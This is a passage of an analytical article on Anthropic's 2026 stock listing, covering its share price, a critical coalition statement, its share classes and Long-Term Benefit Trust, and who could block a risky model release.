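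Neither finding transfers easily to Anthropic. Journalists write more, and more favorably, about IPOs that are already popular, so coverage may partly reflect an IPO's popularity rather than cause its returns. Extra attention matters most to companies that few investors have heard of. Anthropic was the subject of the biggest business story of the week, so one more critical article can have made very little difference to how many people knew about it.

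### Other explanations

Enthusiasm for AI is the simplest explanation for the strong first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that week that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply, as Stan reported. Altman has an interest in saying so, because OpenAI plans to list in 2027. But the orders for Anthropic's shares support his claim, and investors had few other ways to buy into a leading AI developer because Anthropic was the first to list on its own.

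The supply of shares was also small. Anthropic's IPO put about 1.1 billion of its roughly 13 billion shares on the market, including the underwriters' extra shares, and most other holders probably could not sell yet. Such a small supply exaggerates price movements in both directions, which would help explain why the shares gained 11% and then 16% on consecutive trading days without any obvious news about the company.

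Fear of a bubble pushed in the opposite direction. At $91.24 a share, Anthropic was valued at about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months, according to BNN Bloomberg. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, said that "the growth plan is largely priced in", so shareholders would make much money only if Anthropic did better than planned. An investor could hold this view without an opinion about AI safety.

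Technology failures were also in the news. A fault stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours on November 14, and JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa reported a cyberattack on outside suppliers just as Anthropic was listing. The reports on Anthropic's shares do not link these stories to the price, though the stories might have made some people nervous about relying on software.

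Most of these influences were probably much stronger than the statement, and some overlap with it. For example, a fund manager who worries about strict new laws might describe that worry to a reporter as a valuation problem. The coalition's signatures could have added slightly to the worry without the manager mentioning them.

### Mistaken conclusions from the price

Anthropic's shares rose 17% the day after the statement appeared, which shows only that the statement did not outweigh everything else affecting the price. Anthropic's supporters might say the rise means investors ignored the statement, but measuring its effect requires knowing how the shares would have done without it. An outside observer cannot tell whether they would have closed at $97.17 anyway or at $98.15, in which case the statement lowered the price by 1%.

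The statement probably did not cause the fall below $83 on November 24. Investors had known about it for six days, and prices of heavily traded shares usually react to public news within minutes or hours. The shares had also traded far above $83 during those six days, and by November 30 they were reaching new records, while the statement was still online and collecting signatures.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter announced that the statement had passed 1,000 signatures on November 24, the same day that Anthropic's shares first closed below their offer price. The shares had risen by almost half by the end of the next week, but a chart that stopped on November 24 could mislead readers into thinking that the statement had pushed the price down.

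## NPR's report and the concerns about influence

While Anthropic was still a private company, the MisAnthropic Statement accused it of a reckless attempt to amass power. On November 21, two days after the shares began trading, Katie McQue asked in an NPR story whether going public would change the company's priorities. Under the rules Anthropic wrote for its listing, public shareholders have almost no formal power over safety decisions, while the seven founders have a great deal. The founders could abolish the body that is supposed to check them if enough shareholders joined them.

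### NPR's coverage

John Ruwitch covered the sale itself for NPR, starting on November 18 with a story about the record sum. A longer story the next morning, before trading began, explained how a five-year-old company had come to be worth about $1.5 trillion. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital invested in Anthropic early, had asked for $5 billion of shares, the largest request in the firm's 20 years. The analysts Ruwitch quoted had commercial doubts. Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar, for example, said it was unclear how fast businesses would adopt AI, noting that radios spread to most of the United States within a decade but washing machines took several.

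Ruwitch also wrote that "skeptics" had criticized chief executive Dario Amodei for pushing to develop AI rapidly despite his own dire warnings about it. This criticism is close to the first charge in the MisAnthropic Statement. After trading started, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026) updated the story with the jump in the share price.

People have at least three worries about influence at Anthropic. Some fear that investors will sway its safety decisions. Others fear that its founders and employees can overpower the trust meant to restrain them, or that Anthropic itself has too much sway over regulators and AI safety groups. NPR's reporting on the listing mainly addresses what investors, founders and employees could do. It could hardly have included a case of public shareholders changing a safety decision, because Anthropic had been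 public for only two days. The claim that critics of Anthropic are afraid to speak comes from Dan Hendrycks, whose organization led the statement.

### What investors can do

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law gives its directors room to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic says in its prospectus that they must consider the people its conduct materially affects, as well as shareholders and the company's public purpose. They could justify holding back a profitable model simply because it was too dangerous, while an ordinary company's directors would have to argue that doing so would benefit shareholders in the long run.

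The duty allows caution but hardly requires it. It does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic because it is incorporated there, also protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and at a company of Anthropic's size they must own at least $2 million of shares, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. People Anthropic has put at risk cannot sue on this ground unless they own enough shares.

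Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the duty could cause some investors to discount the stock. Investors also had to accept unusually weak voting rights. Anthropic has five classes of shares, and it gives the votes that matter most to classes with no claim on its profits:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
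| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share will give them a majority of the votes on general matters, no matter how many other shares they sell. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story from September, reported that Class A shareholders might have little practical influence.

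KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story, explained that once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Companies once widely used this arrangement to prevent hostile takeovers, because an outsider cannot replace the whole board in one year. Most large US companies have since dropped it so that shareholders can hold directors to account more easily.

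Investors can still sell their shares. A lower share price would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic and cut the value of the shares it uses to pay its staff. For now it could bear this quite easily. Mowshowitz read the prospectus in October and put its cash at $131 billion, and the IPO has added well over $100 billion more. But Anthropic has committed to spending several times that amount on computing over the coming years. If it delays an important model and revenue falls short, it will have to go back to investors for money, and they could demand changes they could never win in a vote. Investors would have had this influence even if Anthropic had stayed private, but the IPO adds a share price that employees can check every day.

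### The trust and the founders

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to balance profit and the public interest at "key junctures", when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. In a 2026 announcement about Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, Anthropic described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

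That check is mainly the right to choose directors. Stokel-Walker (2026) explained in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven, while the founders effectively choose the other three through their control of general votes.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as of October 7, six weeks before the IPO. The trust could fill four seats, a majority, but had filled only three, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive had the deciding vote if the board split three to three, so the one vacancy left the trust without a majority. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before listing, and the tie-breaking rule may have changed.

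The trustees also have to be willing to disagree with the founders, who helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier thought the founders' involvement might help preserve the mission or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

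The seven founders can also dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, but that probably does not give them the majority they need, because Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that they need the employees' support to overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares carry votes on a few special matters, and this may be one of them.

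Shareholders had more power over the trust in its original design. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a safeguard that let a large majority of shareholders override the trustees. The required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. Critics thought this safeguard made the trust too weak. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, and complained that the company had not published the details. The trust agreement was still not public in October 2026, according to loops.

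Outside shareholders can no longer remove the trust by themselves, because the founders must now consent. Any one founder can block the attempt, which protects the trust as long as at least one of them values it. But the founders run the company, and the trust is supposed to restrain the people who run it. If that were its only purpose, they would not need a veto over its abolition.

### A dispute over delaying a model

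Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who studies unequal voting rights, has used a dispute over delaying a model to illustrate the problem. The rules show, up to a point, how such a dispute would proceed.

Suppose Anthropic has finished a powerful model and its safety staff want six more months of testing, but a competitor is about to release something similar. The trust's four directors want to wait, while the founders' three want to release the model now.

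A board vote would delay the model's release, and the founders could not dismiss the four directors, because only the trust can. But the board may never vote. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but dangerous model, and Frazier could not recall "any explicit mandate" that the decision go to the board. Amodei could treat the release as an ordinary business decision. The four directors would then have to step in, and if Amodei ignored them, their last resort would be to replace him as chief executive.

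The founders could respond by trying to dissolve the trust. They would all have to agree and would need to win over other voters, many of whom might want an early release because they own shares. The vote would take time, and the model would stay unreleased meanwhile. Threatening a vote might work faster, since trustees who expect to lose may prefer to compromise.

If the founders want to wait and investors want the model released, the investors would almost certainly lose. They cannot outvote the founders or dissolve the trust without them, and a lawsuit would probably fail because the directors are allowed to put safety first. Anthropic designed its structure for this situation, and the structure seems well suited to it.

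So the structure protects safety decisions from shareholders much better than from the founders. That should reassure anyone who trusts the founders to be more careful than the stock market. The MisAnthropic coalition doesn't trust them, and its complaint is about Anthropic's own ambition, so the company cannot answer it by showing that shareholders have little power.

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast interview with Tallarita, Frazier (2026) considered what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. One possible answer is to state in advance who can stop a release. OpenAI has done this in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, according to Stokel-Walker. The safety committee of its nonprofit parent can halt a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's board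 also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former Trump White House official. If it has a similar power, Frazier had not noticed it.

A formal power may still fail in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. Even so, the episode suggests that a board can lose to the company's employees, particularly when they would rather quit than accept its decision.

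### Money and culture

Anthropic's employees have even more reason to care about such a dispute than OpenAI's did. Their combined stakes are worth an estimated $232 billion, and each founder's is worth more than $20 billion. If a delayed model caused the share price to fall by 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion and the employees would lose about $23 billion in total. Nolan put the number of employees at more than 5,000, so if current staff owned the whole $232 billion, the average stake would be up to $46 million. Early employees surely own much more than recent ones, though, and former employees probably own some of the total.

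Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the IPO, only 1.4% of a $20 billion stake, and the value of the rest still depends on Anthropic's share price. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge weakens the argument that they are simply trying to get rich, but someone who plans to spend $16 billion on good causes may also find it hard to accept a lower share price.

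Fortune (2026) reported in August that, as the IPO approached, Amodei was worried about money taking priority over the mission. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, has pointed to the importance of the company's culture. Voting rules apply mostly to open conflicts, but employees make many smaller decisions that never reach a board, such as whether to report a worrying test result or argue for another week of checks. If employees start to care more about the share price, they may become less careful in these decisions without being told to.

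Nolan's reporting suggests that Anthropic's culture was under strain before the listing. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. A company with thousands of employees has to recruit more widely. Five mostly unnamed people are too few to represent a workforce of that size, and growth may explain what they described better than the IPO does. But both would tend to weaken the culture, since people who join a famous and valuable company are more likely to have come for the pay.

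At the opening bell on November 19, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. Its record from February 2026 is mixed. The company clearly did not bend to political pressure in its dispute with the Pentagon, where Amodei refused to give up limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according to NPR. But in the same month, nine months before it had any public shareholders, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone, partly because of competition, which is hard to describe as resisting business pressure.

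### Anthropic's influence over regulation and the safety field

Anthropic openly says that it wants to influence others. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five goals by which the company judges itself, including making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". Lobbying is therefore part of its stated mission. Whether Anthropic lobbies for strong enough laws is a separate dispute, and its record there is mixed. Either way, a company that helps write the rules for its own industry has a conflict of interest, even if its intentions are good.

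The more serious accusation is that Anthropic's position keeps potential critics quiet. Hendrycks says some safety groups privately agreed with the MisAnthropic Statement but did not sign it because they feared losing relationships or funding. Hendrycks did not name any of the groups or describe a case in which Anthropic had pressured one.

Hendrycks also has reasons to favor this explanation. An organizer would rather believe that absent groups were afraid than that they disagreed, and Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, on safety. But someone who asks many groups to sign is well placed to hear why they refuse. Groups that refused out of fear would be unlikely to say so publicly, so one would expect the lack of names if the claim were true, though one would also expect it if Hendrycks had exaggerated.

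Nolan's account of the split between Anthropic and the safety movement supports part of the claim. For most of its history, Anthropic counted AI safety researchers and policy experts among its closest allies and hired many of its first employees from among them. In a field this small and closely connected, criticizing Anthropic can mean criticizing friends and former colleagues. Groups that test AI models may also need the company's cooperation.

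The same article shows that many people still spoke out, including prominent figures who openly broke with Anthropic in the months before the IPO. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the first day of trading, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, demonstrated outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

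Adler also said that many researchers "believe that Anthropic is the most likely company to get everyone killed". This fits Hendrycks's claim that the field is harsher in private than in public. But both were reporting the opinions of unnamed people, so even together their claims are not strong evidence.

Those who spoke out may have the least to lose. Coxon had already given up a job at Anthropic. Max Tegmark, who signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, chairs the Future of Life Institute, which received a very large cryptocurrency donation in 2021 and depends less than most nonprofits on new donors. But needing money does not always keep a group quiet, since the Center for AI Safety relies on donations and still led the statement.

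The fear about funding is plausible even if Anthropic has never threatened anyone. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that organization when it was called Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's seven founders may soon be even bigger donors. If each keeps the pledge to give away 80% of a $20 billion stake, they will give away $112 billion in total, far more than AI safety groups have ever raised. A nonprofit director who hopes for some of that money has reason to hesitate before signing a statement that calls the donors reckless.

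The donors might fund critics generously, and some would probably see doing so as part of the mission. But the IPO has made the problem larger, because it turned the founders' and employees' shares into money they will soon be able to give away.

A group could also have refused to sign for reasons other than fear. Its staff might think that Anthropic is the safest of the leading companies, or that a campaign against it would help worse ones. They might accept the first two sentences of the statement but not the phrase "reckless attempt to amass power". Some groups avoid open letters altogether. No group appears to have come forward to confirm or dispute Hendrycks's account, and the Anthropic spokesperson's reply in Fortune, that the company remained "true to our vision", did not address it. A withdrawn grant, a cancelled research agreement or a single director willing to speak on the record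 would be much better evidence than anything either side has offered.
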